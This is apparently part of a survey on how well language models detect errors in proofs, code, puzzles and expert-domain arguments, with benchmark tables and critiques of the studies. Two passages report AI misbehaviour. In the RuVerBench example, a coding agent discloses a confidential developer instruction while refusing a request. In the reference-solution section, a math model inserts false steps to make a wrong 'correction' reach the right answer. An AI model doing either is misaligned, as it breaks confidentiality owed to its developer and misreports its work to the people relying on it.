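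Critics can miss gaps in a proof, which are easy to overlook if the rest reads well. For example, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim after proving it for only one input. It also accepted a case analysis in which Claude Sonnet 4 left out one of the cases.

### Size, prompts and reasoning effort

Size alone does not determine how the Qwen3 models rank. The second row of the table below gives the same models' scores when they labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first step labelled "incorrect" as the answer. The two mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token (roughly a word or part of a word), about 3 billion in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 22 billion in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

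| Balanced F1 on the first-error task | 8B | 14B | 32B | 30B-A3B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic names the first wrong step | 34.3 | 37.3 | 26.8 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Critic labels every step | 29.1 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 47.3 | 55.4 |

The 32-billion model scored lower than the 8-billion one on the direct question, but slightly higher when the critics labelled every step. The dip may therefore come largely from the prompt, and with so few solutions some of it could be chance. The gap between the 32-billion model and Qwen3-30B-A3B is harder to explain by the prompt or chance. The two are almost equal in total size, but on the direct question the 32-billion model named the right step in 25 flawed solutions and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 58. The 235-billion model, nearly eight times larger than Qwen3-30B-A3B, was no better on the direct question and 8 points better with step labels.

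Other critics' scores also depended on the prompt. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a capable critic inspect each step more closely. A prompt that works on one benchmark may also fail on another. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a prompt optimized for ProcessBench, which told the critic to be as critical as possible, did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance on Hard2Verify when the model reasoned before answering.

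Reasoning effort had a larger effect than size within OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family. When labelling every step, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter models had balanced F1 scores of 59.7 and 61.5 at the lowest effort setting, and 70.9 and 74.6 at the highest. Majority voting over up to 16 low-effort attempts by the small model gave almost no improvement.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues call the first score the state of the art on ProcessBench, although o1-mini had scored higher. The second score is less precise than it looks, because the reported rates match accepting 10 of 18 correct solutions and locating 23 of 82 first errors, which is probably only half of the benchmark. The drop is still too large to be noise. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models and stricter requirements for justification,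 and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Judging their own solutions, and checking compared with solving

Pandit and colleagues also used the three author models as critics, to compare how each judged its own work and the others' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. This may not be favoritism, because GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, which may simply have been harder to see. All three critics caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that weaker author models make mistakes that are easier to detect. Claude accepted nearly all correct steps, whichever model had written them.

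Pandit and colleagues then asked whether checking a solution is easier than producing one. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share it later labelled correctly. The second share was higher on nearly every problem, which they took as a hopeful sign that a critic can be weaker than the model it checks.

However, the comparison sets a low bar. Suppose a model writes ten steps, six of them correct, and then accepts all ten. Its labels match the experts' on the six correct steps, so it scores 60% both as a writer and as a critic. A model that accepts every step always ties in this way, and one that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones scores higher as a critic. The result does show that the three models could partly tell their wrong steps from their correct ones, but it is weak evidence on whether finding all the errors in a proof is easier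 than writing a correct one.

### Newer critics on Hard2Verify

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models on the same 200 solutions in August 2026. Their critics listed defects and tied each one to particular steps, and the team counted every step listed as one the critic had labelled incorrect. The scores cover judgments of every step, so they can be compared with the step-label results above but not with the first-error table.

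| Critic | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.5 | 69.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 50.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39.9 | 56.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.4 | 53.8 |

Most of these critics still miss a large share of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 is the exception, but with the prompt Pandit and colleagues used, it scored 85.3, no better than the 85.8 of its predecessor, GPT-5. Both may be near the highest score possible given the uncertainty in the labels.

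Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below the 83.1 that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a year earlier, but the prompts differed, so the gap does not show that the newer model is a worse critic. Wang and colleagues told critics to leave out any criticism that was not highly specific, which probably made them flag fewer errors. The model gpt-oss-120B scored 65.4 with this prompt and 74.6 with the original.

Size again predicts scores poorly among the open-weight models. Wang and colleagues class Kimi K2.6 as large, but it scores close to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and well below gpt-oss-120B.

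The team also had several critics judge each solution and combined their findings. Three separate readings by gpt-oss-120B each scored between 67.3 and 69.3. Counting a step as wrong if any of the three flagged it raised the score to 80.2, and having the three copies debate their findings raised it to 82.3. A majority vote scored only 67.4 because the readings seldom flagged the same step, so those that missed an error outvoted the one that found it. This helps explain why voting had not helped in the earlier tests by Pandit and colleagues. The debate cost about $12 for the whole benchmark, compared with $79 for one reading by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 8.6 points lower.

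Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, seem to have no published Hard2Verify scores. GPT-5.4 and the other critics in the table also seem to lack first-error scores. GPT-5.5 has results on a different benchmark, Kong and colleagues' AdvancedMathBench.

### Verdicts on whole olympiad proofs

Many uses of a critic need only a verdict on the whole proof, and smaller models do much better at this than at finding the wrong step. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that frontier models are not needed. They tested critics on three collections of human-graded olympiad proofs written by models. Two of the collections were graded from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as correct. The critics had no reference solution or marking scheme.

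The team compared the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open-weight models, gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. The open-weight models' main weakness was again accepting flawed proofs. On average, their rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models' rate, while their rate of rejecting correct proofs was only 1.1 points higher.

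The gap in consistency was wider, with the smaller models trailing by as much as 25 points. Naik and colleagues measured consistency by giving each critic the same proof and prompt three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. A critic whose verdict changes between runs is hard to rely on for a single proof, even if its average accuracy is good. More reasoning effort made all the models more consistent.

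Prompt wording mattered for frontier models too. When given the one standard prompt, out of three, that demands a strict check of each step, critics caught nearly all the flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2 at high effort lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy. Naik and colleagues suspect that checking step by step makes a critic object to apparent gaps that later parts of the proof fill.

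### Twelve readings of the same proof

Naik and colleagues read the verdicts gpt-oss-120B got wrong and found two common failures. Sometimes the model restated the faulty argument in its own words and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing justification itself, then judged the proof as if it had included that justification.

The team wanted to know whether the smaller models were unable to detect such errors or only needed different prompts. They took 140 flawed proofs, had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each with the help of the reference solution, and used the coding agent Claude Code to search for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120B to the same error. The search produced 12 prompts. At least one of them led the critic to the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs, and the best single prompt did so in 108. One prompt makes use of the critic's habit of filling gaps by having it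 try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs.

This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120B can recognise most of these errors, but weaker evidence that small models in general can. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-35B found errors in 90 of the 140 proofs, and 84.6% of those errors (about 76) matched the descriptions. Claude Code had tuned the prompts on these same proofs for a different critic, so tuning for Qwen might have produced prompts that suited it better.

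Prompts written only to find errors also reject too many correct proofs. Claude Code therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would both catch errors and accept correct proofs. The final ensemble calls the critic 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a prompt for a different check, such as whether the conditions of every theorem used hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem requires. The ensemble accepts the proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

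This rule can improve both rates at once. Suppose, for illustration, a single call catches a certain flaw half the time and accepts a certain correct proof 85% of the time. If the 12 calls were independent, the ensemble would catch the flaw 81% of the time and accept the correct proof 98% of the time. Real calls to one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, which is presumably why using different prompts helps. When Naik and colleagues instead ran the best single prompt 12 times, it did worse than the ensemble, even with the most favorable voting threshold. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt.

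The largest improvement was for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench. Its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models' accuracy on the same problems, and its consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The ensemble also helped the other open-weight models, although Claude Code had used only gpt-oss-120B in the search.

But a model can match a frontier model on balanced accuracy and still catch fewer errors. On IMO-GradingBench, the largest collection, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of the flawed proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro on low effort accepted the same share, but GPT-5.2 on high effort accepted only 5%. The ensemble reached comparable balanced accuracy partly by rejecting fewer correct proofs. GPT-5.2 was still clearly better for someone who mainly wants to avoid approving a false proof.

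### How far apart large and small critics are

Many open-weight critics did very badly on Hard2Verify. This seems to conflict with Naik and colleagues' results, but most of the conflict disappears when the task is the same. Pandit and colleagues also worked out a verdict on each whole solution, treating it as flawed if the critic had marked any step incorrect.

| Critic on Hard2Verify | Whole solution, balanced accuracy | First error, balanced accuracy | First error, balanced F1 |
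|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.9 | 64.0 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9 | 46.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 45.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 57.0 | 49.4 | 2.5 |

On whole solutions, gpt-oss-20B is about 6 points behind GPT-5, similar to the gaps Naik and colleagues found. On the first-error task it is more than 24 points behind by either metric, so the difference comes from the task rather than the metric. It often detected that something was wrong without identifying the right step. For Llama-3.3-70B, which accepts nearly everything, the choice of metric matters a great deal.

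The choice of critics explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Naik and colleagues tested open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 with at least 20 billion parameters. The lowest scores on Hard2Verify came from older models that don't reason at length, such as Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5, and from small process reward models. The studies also used different proofs and grading standards. Together, they support using a recent mid-sized model to judge whether an olympiad proof is correct, especially with several varied prompts, but give much less reason to trust such a model to find the first error.

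### Giving the critic a reference solution

If critics miss errors because they can't solve the problem, giving them a correct solution should help. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on flawed solutions from VtG, which has 1,002 incorrect attempts at grade-school problems, and from the test portion of PRM800K, which has harder problems. Each critic had to name the first wrong step, first without a reference solution and then with one. In a third version, the critic used the reference to write a corrected copy of the student's solution, keeping the student's approach, and then looked for the error.

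| Share of first errors located | No reference | Reference solution | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VtG | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, VtG | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, PRM800K | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PRM800K | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |

Guessing would have located 18.3% of the errors in VtG and 9.5% in PRM800K. The reference solution helped, but these critics still missed more than a third of the errors in grade-school work. A reference solution may use a different method from the student's, with other variables and fewer steps, so the critic has to work out where the two diverge. A corrected copy of the student's solution is easier to compare with the original.

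Model size mattered mainly when the critic had a corrected copy of the solution to compare against. On PRM800K, Llama-3.1 70B and 405B scored about the same without the corrected copy, at 24.5% and 24.1%. With it, the 405B model scored more than 9 points higher than the 70B model.

One critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, did worse with help. Its score on VtG fell from 45.0% to 30.4% with the reference and to 19.1% with the corrected copy. It often left the student's error in its "correction" and added false steps later to make the final answer come out right. It did this at least once on a problem it could solve by itself. More generally, a critic's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it located the error. These tests included only flawed solutions, so they don't measure how often a critic with a reference would accept correct work. The models are also old by now, and the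 paper's title is too sweeping for current ones.

A reference solution appears to help more with recent critics that only have to pass or fail a proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that cheap models match the accuracy of frontier models on IMO-GradingBench when they have the reference solution. Naik and colleagues had found a gap of about 10 points without one. The paper attributes this to the reference reducing the work left for the critic. This makes cheap critics attractive for grading competitions and benchmarks, but it doesn't help with new mathematics, where nobody has a reference.

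Awarding partial credit is harder, even with a reference. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each meant to lower the grade by a specific number of points. They measured how well models' grades agreed with experts' on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements lower the score more. Two experts' grades agreed at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. A few smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed less with the experts when given this material, because they often failed to follow it.

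There were only 48 solutions, and errors planted to fit a marking scheme may differ from natural ones. Still, the leniency is consistent with other results. With a standard grading prompt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview overgraded by 1.35 points on average and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24. Ospanov and colleagues improved agreement by having a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge those arguments. Gemini's agreement rose to 0.63, from 0.46 with the best ordinary prompt.

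The evaluation platform MathArena graded the 2026 USA olympiad with a semi-automatic process that used a jury of models rather than a single model. It did so because the biases of model judges can distort comparisons between the models they grade (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

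## Finding faults in code and in non-mathematical reasoning

Programs make good test material for critics because anyone can run them. If a program gives a wrong output for a valid input, it has a fault, and no expert has to confirm it. In most code benchmarks, however, the critic can only read the program. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reason, which is that running large numbers of programs takes computing power and a managed environment. Running a program also exposes only the faults that the chosen tests reach. A critic that reads the program might notice other faults, but it has to work out what the program would do with untested inputs.

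### What counts as finding a bug

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes a program that should read the heights of ten mountains and print the three greatest. It sorts the heights correctly but then skips any height equal to the one before it. If the two tallest mountains are both 3,000 metres high and the third is lower, it prints two lines instead of three.

A critic could get credit for this bug in three ways. It could give the verdict "incorrect", which random guessing would get right half the time. It could point to the line that skips equal heights, which someone must then compare with an expert's notes. Or it could supply a list of heights with a tie at the top, which a computer can check instantly. Such a test is a witness in the sense used earlier, and it is the hardest of the three to provide because a critic may understand a fault and still fail to construct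 an input that triggers it.

### Verdicts from reading

PaLM-2-L, the strongest critic in the 2023 study by Luo and colleagues, scored only 54% at judging whether short Python programs were correct. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) found that larger models in the Qwen2 and Llama-3.1 families were substantially better at judging code, and that Qwen2-72B roughly matched GPT-4o. Programs for easier exercises were not reliably easier to judge.

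Jiang and colleagues tested 26 critics on 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect item. The critic chooses between two programs, two repairs of a faulty program, or two unit tests (each an input with its expected output). The pairs are based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems whose maintainers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The critic sees every pair in both orders, so one that always prefers the first item scores 50%.

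Reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Even Qwen3-8B beat some specially trained critics with up to 70 billion parameters, so size mattered less here than whether the model reasoned at length. But all the critics were inconsistent, and swapping the order of the two items could change their accuracy considerably. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies of code judging, in which verdicts varied with the model, the task format and the prompt.

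Choosing from a pair is easier than judging one program, because the critic can rely on exactly one of the two being right. Under the standard prompt, general models also had to write their own solution first and compare the candidates with it, so the score partly measures solving ability.

Jiang and colleagues labelled a pair "hard" if few of the strongest critics judged it correctly. 59% of the unit-test pairs were hard, compared with 39% of the program pairs. Among the program pairs, 53% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were hard, compared with 22% of those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This difference may come from how the problems were selected rather than from subtler bugs in Gemini's programs. The team kept a problem only if the author model had both solved it and failed it, so pairs from a model that is better at programming tend to come from harder problems.

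### Breaking a program that is almost right

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, had models write a test that exposes a program's fault instead of judging whether the program is correct. Their benchmark, REFUTE, has 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to contests on the website Codeforces. The critic reads the problem and the program and writes a short script that prints an input. The critic succeeds if the input is valid and the incorrect program's output differs from that of a correct one.

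| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Wrong programs broken, best of five set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 48.7% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% |

Neither letting the models run code, up to ten times per program, nor showing them a correct solution made a consistent difference. Sinha and colleagues conclude that checking a solution can be harder for models than solving the problem.

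The gap between the two columns is large, but they don't measure equally difficult tasks. The team gave priority to programs that had passed every official test until another contestant found an input that broke them. It also removed 58 programs that broke on inputs generated without looking at the code. The remaining bugs are unusually well hidden, while the first column estimates, from contest ratings, performance on whole problems of mixed difficulty. The results show that a model can solve many problems and still miss the subtlest mistakes in other people's solutions, but not that finding a typical bug is harder than writing a correct program.

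### Judging, testing and repairing in VIBEPASS

A year later, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, followed newer models through the whole process of debugging. The benchmark has 173 faulty programs, written by models, for 76 LiveCodeBench problems that most of a panel of three strong models had failed to solve. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The work has three steps:

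1. The model reads the problem and the program and decides whether the program has a bug.
2. If it decides there is one, it writes a test, which must have a valid input and the correct expected output, and which the faulty program must fail.
3. The model repairs the program, and the repaired version must pass all the official tests.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the second step separately, telling the model that a bug existed. The table compares these results with how often each model wrote a correct program for the same problems.

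| Model | Writes a correct program | Says the faulty program is faulty | Writes a working test, told of the bug | Says it is faulty and writes a working test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 83.2 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
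| GPT-5.2-Codex | 71.1 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 63.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.1 | 74.0 | 65.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 48.7 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 46.0 | 57.2 | 39.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 43.4 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 39.9 | 26.0 | 15.6 |

Every program in the set is faulty, so the verdict column measures only how often a model flags faulty code, not how often it wrongly flags correct code. The columns that require a working test are more informative.

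Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that finding faults does not scale with general coding ability is too strong. Across the twelve models, the share of correct programs has a correlation of about 0.8 with the share of working tests written when the model is told of the bug. But this correlation comes from the weaker models, and among the eight that write correct programs most often it is roughly zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro is by far the best model in the table at writing correct programs, yet Claude Opus 4.6 writes a working test 11 percentage points more often when both are told there is a bug, and 27 points more often when they aren't.

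Choosing an input that exposes the fault is the hard part. On average, 86% of the models' inputs were valid, but only 64% made the faulty program go wrong. Once a model had found such an input, it nearly always predicted the correct output. Some of these successes are also easy. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* reports that the median program passes 71% of the official tests, so an official test picked at random would expose it about 29% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did hardly better, finding a revealing input for 32% of the programs.

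The weak models' performance dropped the most when they weren't told that the programs had bugs. GPT-5-Nano wrote a working test for 52% of the programs when it was told they were faulty and for 18% when it had to decide for itself whether they were. Being told made no difference for gpt-oss-120B.

On average, a failing test did not help models repair programs. Eleven models repaired 47.6% of the programs when they knew only that a bug existed, 45.9% when they also received a test from the earlier step, and 41.6% when they first had to write a new one. Many of the tests were wrong, and a wrong test misdirects the repair. Even where both tests worked, the models repaired 64.2% of programs with their own new test, 57.8% with the earlier one and 63.9% with none. Models differed widely in these cases. Salesforce reports that GPT-5.2-Codex's repair rate was 16.9 points higher with its own new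 test than with the earlier one, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was 28.1 points lower.

### Errors in simple reasoning puzzles

Reasoning outside mathematics and code usually can't be checked by running it, so benchmarks rely on people to mark the errors. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) chose puzzles simple enough for annotators without expertise. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets (the "Dyck languages" task).

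In one item, the model has to alphabetize "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final answer includes it and is correct. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistakes were in the four kinds of puzzle they labelled.

The models of 2023 did badly. GPT-4, the best of them, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 39.8% of the solutions when it had to name the step directly. Asking it about each step separately raised this to 52.9%. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 14.8%. Asking about every step also made the models reject more of the correct solutions, since each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

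Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce a different one, and continued from there. As a control, the team had it do the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
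| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |

Knowing where the mistake was clearly helped, and it made relatively few right answers wrong. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, and for four of the five puzzles, about half of the improvement or somewhat more came from just trying again at some point in the reasoning. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, namely that finding the mistake was one important obstacle to self-correction.

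von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the error-finding test with newer models.

| Share of mistakes located | Brackets | Deduction | Arithmetic | Objects | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
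| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 56.5 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 59.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's o3 located over 80% of the mistakes in every puzzle except word sorting, so the 2023 conclusion no longer holds. The improvement over GPT-4 looks somewhat larger than it is, because the GPT-4 scores come from the direct question. GPT-4 reached 90.7% on tracking objects when Tyen and colleagues had it reason about each step in turn. Word sorting is still surprisingly hard for models, given how easily untrained people find the mistakes.

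### Medicine, law, science and Lojban

The puzzles are artificial, and Recchia and colleagues wanted material that a person would need expertise to assess. FindTheFlaws combines five datasets. One has GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. Two have solutions to university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. Another has contest programs with arguments about whether they work. The last, CELS, has short arguments about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar.

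The errors have different origins. GPT-4 made the medical mistakes by itself, and the team chose questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. For the science problems, GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution and experts, most of them with doctorates, made the error subtler. OpenAI similarly had contractors plant bugs in code for its critic model, CriticGPT.

Each critic gave a verdict and described the error. A Claude model then decided whether the description matched the experts' notes. The table gives the share of flawed items where the model found a match. The human experts in the table had not written those notes.

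| Material | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 5.0 | 30.2 | 54.4 | 66.2 | 34.4 |
| Surgery | 44.9 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| Law | 34.7 | 53.6 | 81.9 | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Lojban | 35.0 | 52.5 | 62.4 | 71.5 | 86.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.4 | 41.0 | 65.4 | 61.8 | – |
| University-level theorems | 48.4 | 52.2 | 64.2 | 74.7 | – |
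| Arguments about code | 32.9 | 44.7 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.6 |

Lojban was the only area where the experts were clearly better than every model. o3-mini's verdicts about the programs themselves were right 97.2% of the time, and a human programmer's were right 98.4% of the time.

The models' win on the medical questions is weak evidence that they are better than doctors at finding errors. The two doctors who annotated each question chose the same answer only 61% of the time. Most of the doctors had trained or practised in Britain, while the answer key follows American practice. The exam questions had also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the answers. The Lojban questions came from a random sentence generator, which makes memorized answers much less likely and may help explain why the human expert won there.

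The critics were also too lenient in some fields and too strict in others. On medical answers, all five models accepted at least 93% of the correct ones, but Llama 3.3 caught only 24% of the flawed ones. On graduate-level science, the models caught between 68% and 96% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 38% to 66% of the correct ones. This is the reverse of the leniency critics show towards olympiad proofs. The critics had been told to look for subtle errors, so they probably rejected difficult solutions they couldn't follow. The medical mistakes had already misled one language model, so other models may well have shared them.

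Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues selected arguments that were right about whether a program worked but had faulty reasoning. o3-mini's description of the error matched the expert's in only 23.6% of these cases, and a second human expert's matched in only 26.4%. Because the experts agreed so rarely, some of the failures must come from the labels.

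### Checking an agent's work against a rubric

The critics in FindTheFlaws date from early 2025 or before. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) provides a newer comparison. The critic receives a long piece of work by an AI agent and a single requirement from a rubric (a list of things that good work should do), then decides whether the work meets that requirement.

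In one example, a coding agent must not quote or paraphrase confidential instructions from its developer. When a user asks it to paste a secret key into the chat, it refuses, but reveals one of these instructions in doing so. A model judged that the agent had met the requirement, apparently because the agent was right to refuse.

The benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 such decisions about research reports and 843 about coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens, and the coding records, which include every command and failed attempt, average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled the decisions independently, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of requirement.

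| Critic | Research reports | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 88.9 | 77.1 |

Several open-weight models did as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on research reports. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, an old and weak model, the other 17 critics' scores span 9 points on reports and 19 on coding. Peng and colleagues attribute the wider range on coding to the long, disordered coding records, in which the relevant evidence may be spread over dozens of tool calls. Asking about four or five requirements at once lowered every tested model's score on coding, often by more than 10 points, but made little difference on reports.

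These scores are high partly because the task is easier than open-ended critique. The rubric lists exactly what the critic should look for, and the team removed vague or unverifiable requirements. A critic could score well here and still miss a fault that the rubric omits.

Critics with similar scores made different mistakes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, sometimes treating optional steps as required, but lenient about reports. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be lenient about coding and strict about reports.

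### Size and family, field by field

Only some of these benchmarks include both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and in those the benefit of size varies widely.

| Field and measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programs, working test | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 26.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 68.8 | 42.8 |
| Contest programs, working test | GPT-5-Nano: 52.0 | GPT-5-Mini: 60.7 | 8.7 |
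| Agentic coding, balanced accuracy | gpt-oss-20B: 72.3 | gpt-oss-120B: 77.1 | 4.8 |
| Agentic coding, balanced accuracy | Qwen3.5-9B: 71.6 | Qwen3.5-122B: 75.0 | 3.4 |
| Research reports, balanced accuracy | gpt-oss-20B: 85.6 | gpt-oss-120B: 88.9 | 3.3 |
| Research reports, balanced accuracy | Qwen3.5-9B: 88.1 | Qwen3.5-122B: 89.3 | 1.2 |

The gains are largest on contest programs, but Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because the share of working tests can range from 0 to 100, while guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 50. Still, size seems to matter more when the critic has to prove the fault exists than when it only has to answer yes or no.

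Within Qwen3.5, scores don't rise steadily with size either. On coding, the versions with 9, 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters scored 71.6, 74.0, 70.8 and 75.0. The 35-billion version may have scored lower because it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. On reports, the 27-billion version scored highest of the four.

On the reasoning puzzles, training mattered more than size. Between two reasoning models, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama on all five puzzles. The two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B are the same size, but the one that reasons at length scored 48 points higher on word sorting and 23 points higher on brackets. The two scored nearly the same on arithmetic and object tracking.

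FindTheFlaws has no pair of models that differ only in size, but its results suggest that some families are better in particular fields. In law, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet described 80% and 82% of the errors correctly, against 54% for GPT-4o and 46% for o3-mini. A Claude model graded the descriptions, which may have helped the other Claude models. The gap was smaller when only the verdicts were scored, with the two Claude models right 81% and 89% of the time and the two OpenAI models 77% and 72%. There were also only ten law questions. In surgery the two families were about equal, and in Lojban o3-mini beat both Claude models.

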